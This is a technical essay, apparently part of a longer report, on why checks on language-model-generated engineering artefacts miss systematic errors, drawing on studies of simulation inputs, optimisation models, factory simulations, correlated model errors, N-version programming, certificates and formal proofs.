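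Suppose the request gives a conductivity of 30 and the input has it right, but the model wrote 3 in its summary of the request. The report then lists the correct 30 as a violation, and the model changes it to 3. This pattern accounted for 28 of the 35 GPT-5.4 mini inputs that got worse after the report, and 30 of the 54 for GPT-5.4. When the models checked their own work against the same flawed summaries, the pattern appeared in none of GPT-5.4 mini's cases and two of GPT-5.4's. An execution check would not have caught the damage, because slightly more of GPT-5.4's inputs ran after the report than after the self-check (143 versus 138).

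The researchers then fixed a third of the correctable errors in the summaries, then two thirds, then all of them. At each step, results with the report improved relative to the self-check for all three models the report had harmed, and once every correctable error was fixed, the report did better than the self-check for each of them. GPT-5.4 had the most accurate summaries of the seven models in the full comparison, yet the report hurt it more than it hurt most of the others. A team therefore can't assume that a mostly correct specification makes this kind of repair safe. Somebody should confirm the specification before an automatic repair relies on it, because the verifier only measures conformance to the specification it receives.

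### A wrong model with the right optimum

If a benchmark supplies the correct optimal value, an evaluator can compare it with the value an optimisation model produces. Agreement is weak evidence that the model describes the right problem, even though this test appears stronger than checking that the model runs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain this weakness in *ORGEval* with an example about a car maker.

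The maker builds sedans and SUVs. A sedan takes one hour of labour and an SUV takes two. In a version with slightly changed prices, a sedan earns $30,000 and an SUV $70,000. With x sedans, y SUVs and 80 hours of labour, the correct model (in thousands of dollars) is

maximise 30x + 70y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 80 and x, y ≥ 0.

An SUV earns $35,000 per hour of labour and a sedan $30,000, so the best plan is 40 SUVs for $2.8 million. Now suppose the generator adds a limit that the client never mentioned:

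x + y ≤ 40.

The plan of 40 SUVs just meets this limit, so the wrong model returns the same plan as the correct one, worth $2.8 million. If the maker hires more people and has 200 hours, the correct model returns a plan of 100 SUVs, worth $7 million. The wrong model still returns 40 SUVs, worth $4.2 million less.

The example doesn't work as published with Wang and colleagues' original prices of 30 and 50, because the best plan with 80 hours is 80 sedans for 2,400, while the wrong model allows at most 2,000. Comparing the optimal values would then reveal the extra limit. Whether this comparison catches the mistake therefore depends on the data.

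Running the model on a second set of data can expose the error with little effort, provided that the faulty part of the model affects the new result. Labour is the only limit in the request, so doubling the hours must double the revenue. Going from 80 to 160 hours exposes the error because the wrong model's revenue stays at $2.8 million, but going from 40 to 80 misses it because the correct and wrong models both go from 20 SUVs to 40. Checking only that more labour doesn't reduce the revenue would miss the error at any capacity.

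Wang and colleagues compare the models' structures, so their test doesn't depend on the data. Their program turns each model into a graph, with a node for every variable and every constraint, and tests whether the two graphs are the same apart from the order of the nodes. The extra limit adds a node, so the wrong model fails at any capacity. But the test needs a correct model to compare with. It also rejects some correct answers, such as one that introduces an extra variable for unused labour, so failing it doesn't prove an error.

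Checking the optimal value can miss errors in practice too. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine 6,292 optimisation models written by language models. Among those with the right optimal value, up to 31.1% contained an error, depending on the generator. Typical errors in their classification include turning "exactly two" into "at most two", allowing fractions of things that come only in whole numbers, and stating a constraint in the mathematics but leaving it out of the code.

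Errors of this kind also seem harder for a model to correct. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial planning problems. Programs that ran but misrepresented the problem outnumbered those that crashed or had no feasible solution. Three rounds of self-correction fixed only 21.4% of the programs that misrepresented the problem, compared with 66.7% of those that crashed or had no feasible solution. The benchmark scores in *SemOPT* count an answer as correct when its optimal value matches the reference value, so they would miss the car maker's extra limit.

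### Silent errors and the checks that expose them

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) sort errors by how visible they are, into benign, loud and silent. Suppose a simulation of moving atoms should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error because it only wastes computing time. A step of 10 is a loud error because it crashes the run. A step of 3 is a silent error because the run finishes but the results are corrupted.

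A team can judge how worried to be by how visible an error is. Sorting silent errors by which part of the simulation is wrong helps the team choose a check.

| What is wrong | Example | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a number | a gas enters four times too fast | calculate a speed, total or duration by hand |
| The form of an equation | gas transport ignores changes in density | switch off the reactions and see whether the gas mixture stays uniform |
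| The place where a value applies | a sealing rock has the permeability of the rock below it | list the values for each region and boundary beside the request |
| The starting state or the treatment of time | a steady solution in place of a changing one | compare the field at time zero with the requested initial state |
| The resolution | grid cells wider than the layer where a reaction happens | halve the grid spacing or time step and compare |
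| The analysis of the results | displacement measured from the wrong reference point | run the analysis on a case with a known answer |

Wrong numbers often survive because the usual tests compare parts of the simulation with each other. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher new to the field who used GPT and Claude to build a six-stage MOOSE model of a reactor for growing graphene. At the third stage, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas at 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The test for that stage required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the speed at the inlet. That ratio doesn't depend on the inlet speed, so the test couldn't catch the error, which lasted for thirteen more prompts.

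A short calculation would have revealed the error. The supply is 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. The reactor's low pressure increases the gas's volume by a factor of 950, and warming it to 300 K increases it by a further factor of 1.10. Dividing the resulting flow by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives a mean velocity of 3.45 m/s. The original test is also flawed, because its factor of two holds only for a round tube. In a flat two-dimensional model, which the researcher eventually needed, the factor is 1.5, so the test would reject a correct flow.

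Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, found a similar gap in simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. The request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then stop. Some generated inputs specified 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop the injection. The mass balance check still passed because the stored mass had grown by the amount injected. Comparing the stored mass with the requested rate times the requested duration, about 252 million kg, catches both mistakes.

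The time a simulated process takes can be just as revealing. Late in the graphene project, Claude inverted the formula for gas density, and the simulated surface was 98.5% covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast. Neither the mass balance, which was nearly perfect, nor the coverage, which stayed between 0 and 1, showed the error. Chiang and He recommend estimating a rough filling time by dividing the number of surface sites by the expected deposition rate, then inspecting the equations if the simulated surface fills more than ten times faster than the estimate.

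**A wrong equation** needs a situation in which the correct one has an obvious solution. In the graphene reactor, methane flows through a furnace and reacts on a copper surface. Let ρ be the gas density, u its velocity and Y the fraction of methane. The correct transport term is ∇·(ρuY), where the operator ∇· measures the net flow out of a point. In steady flow, mass conservation requires ∇·(ρu) = 0. If Y is uniform,

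∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0,

so a uniform mixture stays uniform. Both assistants at first left out the density and used ∇·(uY). With uniform Y, that term equals Y ∇·u, which is not zero because the gas expands as it heats up. The simulation therefore lost methane in the hot zone with no reaction at all, and the loss looked like chemistry. One attempted workaround made it worse and left only 27% of the inlet's methane fraction. With the reactions switched off, any such loss must be an error. Chiang and He set the limit at a 0.01% difference between inlet and outlet, which the corrected model met.

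This test requires one extra run. It would not have caught the inverted density in the surface reaction formula, because that formula has no effect when the reactions are off.

Misplaced values are harder to find by physical reasoning than impossible ones, since each may be reasonable somewhere else in the model. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in a storage simulation and switched off the checks on the input. Five of the runs crashed or failed a check on the results. One of the two runs that passed gave the sealing rock the permeability of the storage rock, which had too little effect within the simulated period to trip any check. A longer simulation might reveal the leak, but comparing each region's permeability with the request takes seconds. The other run that passed had a negative density for the solid rock, which is physically impossible, and a test for positive values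 would catch it.

The time-zero comparison can catch errors in the starting state or the treatment of time. For example, it exposes a steady calculation because there is no initial field to compare. It would miss a wrong material property that only affects later times.

**Poor resolution** can spoil a simulation whose equations are all correct. Two of the MooseBench inputs that satisfied every check had errors of about 100%. In both problems, the reaction took place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the grid cells were 1 and 2 mm wide. The expert references used even wider cells of 2.5 and 5 mm, so the reference solutions were unreliable too. A refinement test can detect this problem by comparing results from coarser and finer grids, or from longer and shorter time steps. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step of another simulation 1,000 times longer and turned off a safeguard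 in the solver. The results passed all the physics checks but differed from the baseline by up to 8.57%.

**Errors in the analysis** arise after the simulation has finished correctly. Park and colleagues asked an agent to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery liquid. The agent often chose an option that measures each ion's movement relative to the average position of the ions instead of that of the whole liquid. Without help interpreting the software's manual, it produced a correct script in 1 of 100 attempts. Adding a second model to mark the relevant passages raised the success rate to 66%.

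A second run with a known answer can reveal a silent error. Park and colleagues write that silent errors leave no signal in the output and that only an inspection of the script can catch them, which is true of a single finished run. If the analysis includes only one ion, that ion is its own average, so the faulty option shows no movement even when the ion has crossed the box. Similarly, a short run without heat exchange should conserve energy, and a time step that is too long will usually make the energy drift.

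Checking that the final answer falls within a plausible range is a much weaker test. When Park and colleagues' agents calculated lithium diffusivity in a longer workflow, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed its checks while reporting a value within a factor of two of the reference. A committee of models that reviewed each step reduced this to 7.5%. Of 30 complete runs with the committee, 4 still delivered a silent error to the user.

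## Why systematic errors survive checking

A deterministic check always accepts some mistakes and always rejects others. The retry formula instead assumes that every wrong artefact has the same chance of passing, say 30%. If a generator keeps making a mistake that the check accepts, neither more attempts nor more runs of the check will remove it.

### Sorting outputs into modes

Take one task and sort the generator's possible outputs into groups, or modes. One mode holds the correct artefacts. Every other mode holds artefacts with a particular mistake, divided finely enough that the check gives the same verdict on all of them. Let p be the probability of the correct mode and q_i the probability of error mode i. Let v_i be 1 if the check passes that mode and 0 if it rejects it. A necessary-condition check passes every correct artefact, so

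P(correct | pass) = p / (p + v₁q₁ + v₂q₂ + … + vₙqₙ).

Suppose that 10% of the outputs are correct, 50% contain mistakes the check detects and 40% contain mistakes it can't detect. Half of the outputs pass, and 20% of those are correct. The check has doubled the share of correct outputs, but retrying until an output passes can't raise it further. With five attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one output passes, but the accepted output still has an 80% chance of being wrong.

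If the correct mode has probability zero, every accepted output is wrong. Outputs still pass at the usual rate, so the team cannot detect the problem from the workflow's log. They would notice only if the check rejected all the error modes, because then no output would pass.

Voting among the passing outputs removes scattered errors but can make a systematic error more likely to be selected. In the example, the undetectable errors outnumber the correct outputs four to one. If they all contain the same mistake, a vote over many attempts will almost always choose it, and the share of correct results falls from 20% to nearly zero. If the 40% consisted of eight different mistakes at 5% each, the correct answer would be the most common one, and the vote would almost always choose it.

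### Why the average misleads and a second run adds nothing

An average false-pass rate doesn't show whether the errors that pass are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose a generator is right half the time on each of 100 tasks, and a check passes 30% of its wrong outputs overall. If the check passes 30% of the wrong outputs on every task, retrying until an output passes gives a correct result 77% of the time on each task. If the check instead rejects every error on 70 tasks and accepts every error on the other 30, retrying gives a correct result every time on the 70 and half the time on the 30.

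Over all 100 tasks, the concentrated case gives the better result, 85% correct against 77%. But it is risky if the mix of work changes. If the 30 tasks are beams with pinned supports and the next project consists only of such beams, the false-pass rate on that project is 100%, even though the team measured 30%.

Running a deterministic check twice leaves the false-pass rate at 30%, because the second run always gives the same result as the first. The average can also be misread as a separate 30% chance that a wrong artefact passes each run, in which case only 9% would pass both. Iyengar proves that taking the majority result of any number of runs also leaves the rate unchanged.

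A language-model judge can change its verdict between runs, so repeating it can change the result, though not always for the better. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer on 90% of calls. For wrong answers, the acceptance rate is 70% for six in ten of them and 10% for the rest, so a single call accepts 46% of wrong answers on average. Taking the majority verdict over a very large number of calls accepts every correct answer, but also 60% of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 66% to 62.5%. In general, extra calls lower this share when they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

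### A repeated mistake in factory simulations

The clearest engineering example is *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026). A discrete-event simulation follows parts through a factory as a sequence of events, such as a machine finishing a part or a forklift arriving. Engineers use it to decide how many machines, buffers and workers a plant needs. The paper introduces SimuLean, an open-source simulator that language-model agents can operate through commands such as "add a machine" and "connect".

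The researchers wrote 18 modelling tasks, from a single machine to production lines with published data, and a reference model for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 243 attempts in total, using several versions of the tools. A separate program ran each finished model 100 times and compared it with the reference. To count as valid, a model had to match the reference within 5% on output rates and utilisation (the share of time a machine or worker is busy), and within 15% on queue contents and waiting times.

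The workflow also had a gate, which built the model and ran it briefly to check for crashes, stalls and deadlocks. It blocked none of the 216 attempts that went through it. Six of these ran out of tokens and left no model. Of the other 210, 26 were wrong and all 26 passed the gate, so the residual error rate was 12% and the false-pass rate was 100%. Without the gate, 23 of 27 further attempts produced valid models, compared with 24 of 27 on the same tasks with it, so removing it made no detectable difference.

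Across all 243 attempts there were 30 silent errors, and half of them were the same mistake.

| Mistake | Attempts | Flagged by the added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled when it had already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Priority rule added that nobody requested | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handling modelled differently from the request | 1 | 0 |

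In the task with the break, one operator serves two stations. The agents stopped the stations for the break but not the operator. A part that was on a machine when the break began kept its operator, and the simulator recorded the whole break as working time. The operator's utilisation came out at 0.94 instead of 0.88, while output and queue contents were correct. The mistake occurred in 15 of the 18 attempts, with both models and under every version of the tools. In the mode model, this means that the correct mode had a probability of about one in six. The gate accepted the dominant error every time.

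The doubled-demand case is close to one in which the correct answer has no chance of appearing. According to the request, demand had doubled, but the starting model supplied with it already contained the doubled figure. The agents doubled it again in all nine attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, nine failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 28%, so a correct answer may have been possible. Many people would probably have read the request as the agents did, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class it as ambiguous.

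After seeing these failures, they wrote eight checks on the behaviour of a model that need no reference. One requires that no worker is busy while the station being served is stopped. Others require that parts reach the exit, that no parts appear or vanish, and that the model obeys Little's law,

L = λW,

where L is the average number of parts in the system, λ the rate at which they arrive and W the average time each one spends there. If 10 parts arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, there must be 5 in the system on average.

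Together, the eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. The check on busy workers caught all 15 break errors without a false alarm. The only other error flagged was a model with the wrong unit of time, which was caught by accident. Little's law holds over long periods, but in a short run many parts are still waiting at the end, and their unfinished waits distort W. This distortion triggered the accidental detection and caused most of the false alarms.

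The check on busy workers alone would have left 222 models, of which 6.8% were wrong. Adding the other seven checks would have left 200, of which 7.0% were wrong, because those seven removed 21 valid models and only one more wrong one.

Checking Little's law can't detect a wrong unit of time. If every duration in the model is 60 times too long, λ is 60 times too low and W is 60 times too high, so their product doesn't change. Two of the agents' models had an output 60 times too low for this reason but still identified the best arrangement of buffers.

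Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira fixed the checks before applying them, but they call the results exploratory because they already knew the failures when they wrote the checks. In their other experiment, they planted 45 defects, such as wrong routings and capacities, in correct models. The eight checks caught 11 of these (24%), the gate caught 4 and comparison with a reference caught 32. The planted defects differ from the agents' own mistakes, so the drop from 53% to 24% is only a rough measure of how much knowing the failures helped. Still, a team should expect its checks to miss new kinds of error more often than the kinds it had in mind when writing them.

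The study is also limited because the researchers wrote the tasks and references themselves, tested two models from one company, and ran each task only three times per condition.

### Asking a second model

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, a team could ask another model the same question and look for disagreement. This exposes the mistake only if the second model doesn't make it too.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.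 Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even from different companies.

Models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, partly because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A workflow that relies on disagreement to flag errors will miss these shared errors whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores, because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

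How often two models accept the same error depends on how accurate they are as well as on how similar they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept a false claim as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, they do so 3.7% of the time.

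Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while on simple factual statements the share was below 3%. Choosing the two models from different families barely helped. Under one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Under another method, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model for its accuracy would often help more than choosing it for its difference from the first.

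They also tried to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers, by showing each model a claim and its opposite. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the test misses its error, even when two models share it. Little's law likewise still holds when the arrival rate and the time in the system use the same wrong unit of time.

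### Asking many models

Voting, or any other method that picks one of several models' answers, fails on every task that all the models get wrong. If such tasks make up a share β of the total, the method is right at most 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, though this figure rests on only 17 problems, and 7.9% on programming tasks graded by running the code.

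Comparing the models in pairs doesn't reveal β, the share of tasks on which all of them fail. Take three models and 100 tasks. In the first case, all three fail on 25 tasks, and each fails alone on a different 25. In the second case, all three succeed on 25 tasks, and each pair fails together on a different 25. In both cases every model fails on 50 tasks and every pair fails together on 25, as if the models were independent. But β is 25% in the first case and zero in the second. Chen's estimate of β from pairwise correlations was about 2% for the mathematics problems, less than half the measured rate.

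Below this ceiling, correlated errors reduce what each extra vote is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language-model judges. The standard formula for correlated votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

so the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

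A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify it.

A team can improve on this by choosing its models for diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with equally capable ones on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction came on the hardest benchmark, partly because the diverse groups reached no majority on 5.5 more questions per 100. That is still an improvement for a workflow that can pass unanswered requests to a person.

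### Programs written independently

Engineers met the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority output. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

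Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, we would expect about 126 tests with multiple failures, given the programs' individual failure rates.

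Some of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove individual slips and leave shared misconceptions. The mode model predicts the same when a check filters a language model's outputs, because undetectable mistakes then make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

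Knight and Leveson's result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some proponents of N-version programming of misstating the pair's work. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to one application and did not claim that the method never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

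Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical shortcut. The program had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault wrongly rejects a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages.

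Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on almost the same tests. Voting prevented failures from individual faults, but not from the shared fault when at least two of the three programs had it.

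*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit over 224 programming problems and 12 mostly older models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so a team that wants diversity has to use different models.

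Independent versions can also expose errors by disagreeing with an existing result. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop. Three versions it wrote in ordinary Python gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per product, but the experts' model gave 4.84. They traced the gap to an error in the experts' model, which reserved the wrong crane for one step. After the correction, the experts' model gave 4.98.

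The three Python versions had agreed to within 1%, but all three were about 3% too high because the description they worked from contained the same crane error. Their agreement did not prove that they were right, but it made a slip in any one of them an unlikely explanation for the gap. Agreement with the published figure did not show that a model was right either, because the SimuLean versions that came closest to it were ones whose agents had simplified some of the rules.

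### When an added check helps

An added check removes a recurring mistake only if it tests something the mistake changes. The table shows how to look for such a change in the beam example from the start, by comparing the beam the client wants with the one the generator keeps calculating. EI is the bending stiffness in kN·m².

| Quantity | Simply supported beam | Beam with fixed ends |
|---|---|---|
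| Reactions | 36 and 36 kN | 36 and 36 kN |
| Second derivative of the moment diagram | −12 kN/m | −12 kN/m |
| Moment at the ends | 0 | −36 kN·m |
| Rotation at the ends, in radians | 108/EI | 0 |

The earlier checks tested the first three quantities, of which only the end moment differs between the two beams. The rotation also distinguishes them, because the ends of a simply supported beam must rotate under this load. A reported rotation of zero therefore proves that the supports are wrong.

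Suppose that 20% of the generator's answers are correct, 60% wrongly assume fixed ends and 20% contain slips that violate equilibrium. An equilibrium check removes the slips, so 25% of the passing answers are correct. The fixed-end answers also pass the symmetry and curvature checks, so adding those checks leaves the share at 25%. Adding the end-moment check instead raises it to 100%, because that check rejects the fixed-end answers. The rotation check rejects the same answers, so adding it as well would not change the result here.

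The better check also makes the loop slower. With equilibrium alone, 80% of attempts pass, so the workflow needs 1.25 attempts on average. With the end-moment check, only the correct 20% pass, so the average rises to five. If the generator always assumes fixed ends, no attempt passes. That costs money, but the team learns that the generator can't do the task, whereas the equilibrium check would have approved 36 kN·m every time.

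By the same reasoning, Iyengar derives that adding a second generator helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails. The rates at which two small models from different companies solved individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the second mostly struggled with the same problems as the first.

### Recurring errors are cheap to target once found

Repetition also makes an error easier to find and check for. A mistake that appears in 15 of 18 attempts will show up in at least one of two attempts about 97% of the time, so a team that knows the right answer to one such task will soon find it. A single check can then catch every instance, as the check on busy workers did, whereas fifteen unrelated mistakes might have needed fifteen checks. For the launch program, one test with three points almost in a line would expose the circle shortcut in any language.

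Someone still has to find a systematic error the first time, and the output alone may not reveal it. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira needed reference models to find such errors, and Ron and colleagues needed a trusted program. Thoroughly checking a few outputs from each kind of task is therefore likely to reveal more about systematic errors than running the existing checks on thousands. Knight and Leveson made a related suggestion in 1986. They thought that programmers might need to stop relying on chance to make their versions of a program differ and use methods like those of hardware designers, who study how components fail together and change the design accordingly.

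A team can sometimes remove the mistake at its source. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the factory models as Python code, its instructions defined a busy operator as one working on a part, and it got the task with the break right in all three attempts. The switch to Python may also have helped. In SimuLean, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira expect that adding a break schedule for the workers themselves, which the simulator lacked, would prevent the error.

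The doubled demand needs a different remedy because the models containing it were internally consistent, so no check on their behaviour could flag it. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list the ambiguities in a request before building, but they did not test this. No agent asked a question in any of the 243 attempts.

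## Sufficient checks and the specification they rely on

A sufficient check rejects every wrong artefact, so it stops systematic errors as well as random ones. To build one, engineers can ask for evidence along with the answer, test the artefact on every input it could receive, or prove that it meets a formal specification. All three methods compare the artefact with a specification, so none can detect a specification that misstates the request.

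### Answers that come with evidence

A certificate, or witness, is extra output that makes an answer easy to verify. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Both numbers are divisible by 18, but that is only a necessary condition, and a wrong answer of 9 would pass it too. Now suppose the program also supplies the equation

18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198.

The equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 shows that any number dividing both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. Checking the equation and confirming that 18 divides both numbers proves the answer correct, even if the program contains mistakes. A program that answered 9 could not supply such an equation, because adding or subtracting whole multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the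 method behind this equation as an example of a certifying algorithm, one that returns a witness with every output.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts that the developers of one library of graph algorithms adopted certificates in about 1995, after their program for recognising planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, had declared some planar graphs non-planar. A certifying version must support a verdict of "non-planar" by pointing to one of two known patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. A planar graph contains neither, so the faulty program could not have produced valid evidence. A wrong answer now goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails. The developers considered their checkers simple enough for anyone to see that they were right, while the 2013 framework adds a formal proof of the checker.

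Certificates work best when finding an answer is hard but checking it is easy. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the example of Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is quick but finding one may require a long search. They stress that a certificate applies to a single output, whereas an accuracy of 99.9% doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. In one system they discuss, a neural network reads the digits from a picture and a conventional solver fills in the grid. The completed grids always obey the rules, so the remaining errors come from misread digits. A language model that turns a request into input for a solver can make the same kind of error.

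### An optimal plan for the wrong factory

Take a factory that makes two products. A batch of the first earns $3,000 and a batch of the second earns $2,000. The machine has time for four batches in all, and there is material for only two batches of the first product. With x and y for the number of batches, the generator writes

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2 and x, y ≥ 0.

The solver returns x = 2 and y = 2, which earns 10, or $10,000. Substitution shows that the plan respects the limits, but not that it is the best one. For that, the solver also returns a multiplier for each limit, called a dual value. Here the dual values are 2 and 1. Multiplying the first limit by 2 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives

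2(x + y) + x = 3x + 2y ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

The left-hand side equals the earnings, so no permitted plan can earn more than 10. Since the plan (2, 2) earns 10, it is optimal.

Other multipliers can give a bound that is true but too loose. With 3 and 0, the sum is 3x + 3y ≤ 12, which shows that earnings can't exceed 12 but not that they can't exceed 10. A checker given these multipliers could not confirm a correct answer. For a linear program with an optimal solution, suitable multipliers always exist. If the quantities must be whole numbers, suitable multipliers may not exist. For example, the largest whole number x with 2x ≤ 3 is 1, but the best bound from a multiplier is 1.5.

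None of this proves that the factory can carry out the plan. Suppose a batch of the second product takes twice as much machine time as a batch of the first. The correct limit is then x + 2y ≤ 4, and the plan (2, 2) needs six units of machine time when only four are available. The best plan is (2, 1), which earns $8,000. The certificate for $10,000 is still valid for the program that was solved, but that program has the wrong machine-time limit. *RobustOPT* (2026) also notes that a certificate of optimality takes the model being solved as given.

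Some tools check the model as well as the solution. *FLARE* (2026) produces machine-checkable proofs that one optimisation model is a reformulation of another, and *RobustOPT* tests whether a reformulated model gives a particular decision the same feasibility and worst-case cost as the original. Both can catch reformulation mistakes, but someone must still judge whether the original model fits the factory. *FLARE* also depends on both models being translated faithfully into the prover's language.

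Within these limits, an exact certificate is more reliable than a language model's assessment. *ORSMT* (2026) describes an assignment of companies to stores with a total cost of 34, which exact checks certified as optimal. A language-model verifier rejected it and proposed an alternative, also with a stated total of 34, but the costs it listed for that alternative (4, 9, 12, 6 and 6) add up to 37. The workflow kept the correct answer because of the certificate.

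### Testing every input, or proving the rest

If an artefact accepts only a few inputs, a program can test them all. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers and an incoming carry has nine input bits, so 512 tests cover every case. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second. When there are too many inputs to test, a team must restrict them or use a proof instead.

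Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, compared the two approaches on eight programming tasks, using code written by language models and variants with planted bugs. The tests covered up to 3.6 million calls per task, and 1,535 requirement checks passed on those calls. A solver proved that 1,517 of these held for every input the interface could carry. Seven others failed on inputs outside the tested set. For example, one variant of a function that hides card numbers treated superscript digits as ordinary digits and so revealed too much of the number.

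For the other 11, the solver could establish only that no short sequence of calls caused a failure. Four of these, all concerning gift-card programs, failed on longer sequences. The solver had found no failures within 10 calls, but they occurred at calls 21, 41 and 4,155. Testing every case in a bounded set is therefore a sufficient check for that set, but provides only evidence about cases outside it.

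### What a proof loop established, and what it left to tests

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a large collection of security software that coding agents wrote and verified. The agents first used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal analysis. They also wrote contracts, which state what each routine requires and guarantees. A program called GNATprove turned the code and contracts into proof obligations, such as "this index always lies inside the array", and passed them to automatic solvers. When an obligation remained unproved, the agent received an error message, often with a counterexample, and revised the code or the contracts.

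GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations, but for most of the components the proofs cover only the absence of run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their storage or reads outside an array. An encryption routine that always returned zeros could satisfy all of those obligations.

| Component | What the prover established | What other checks covered |
|---|---|---|
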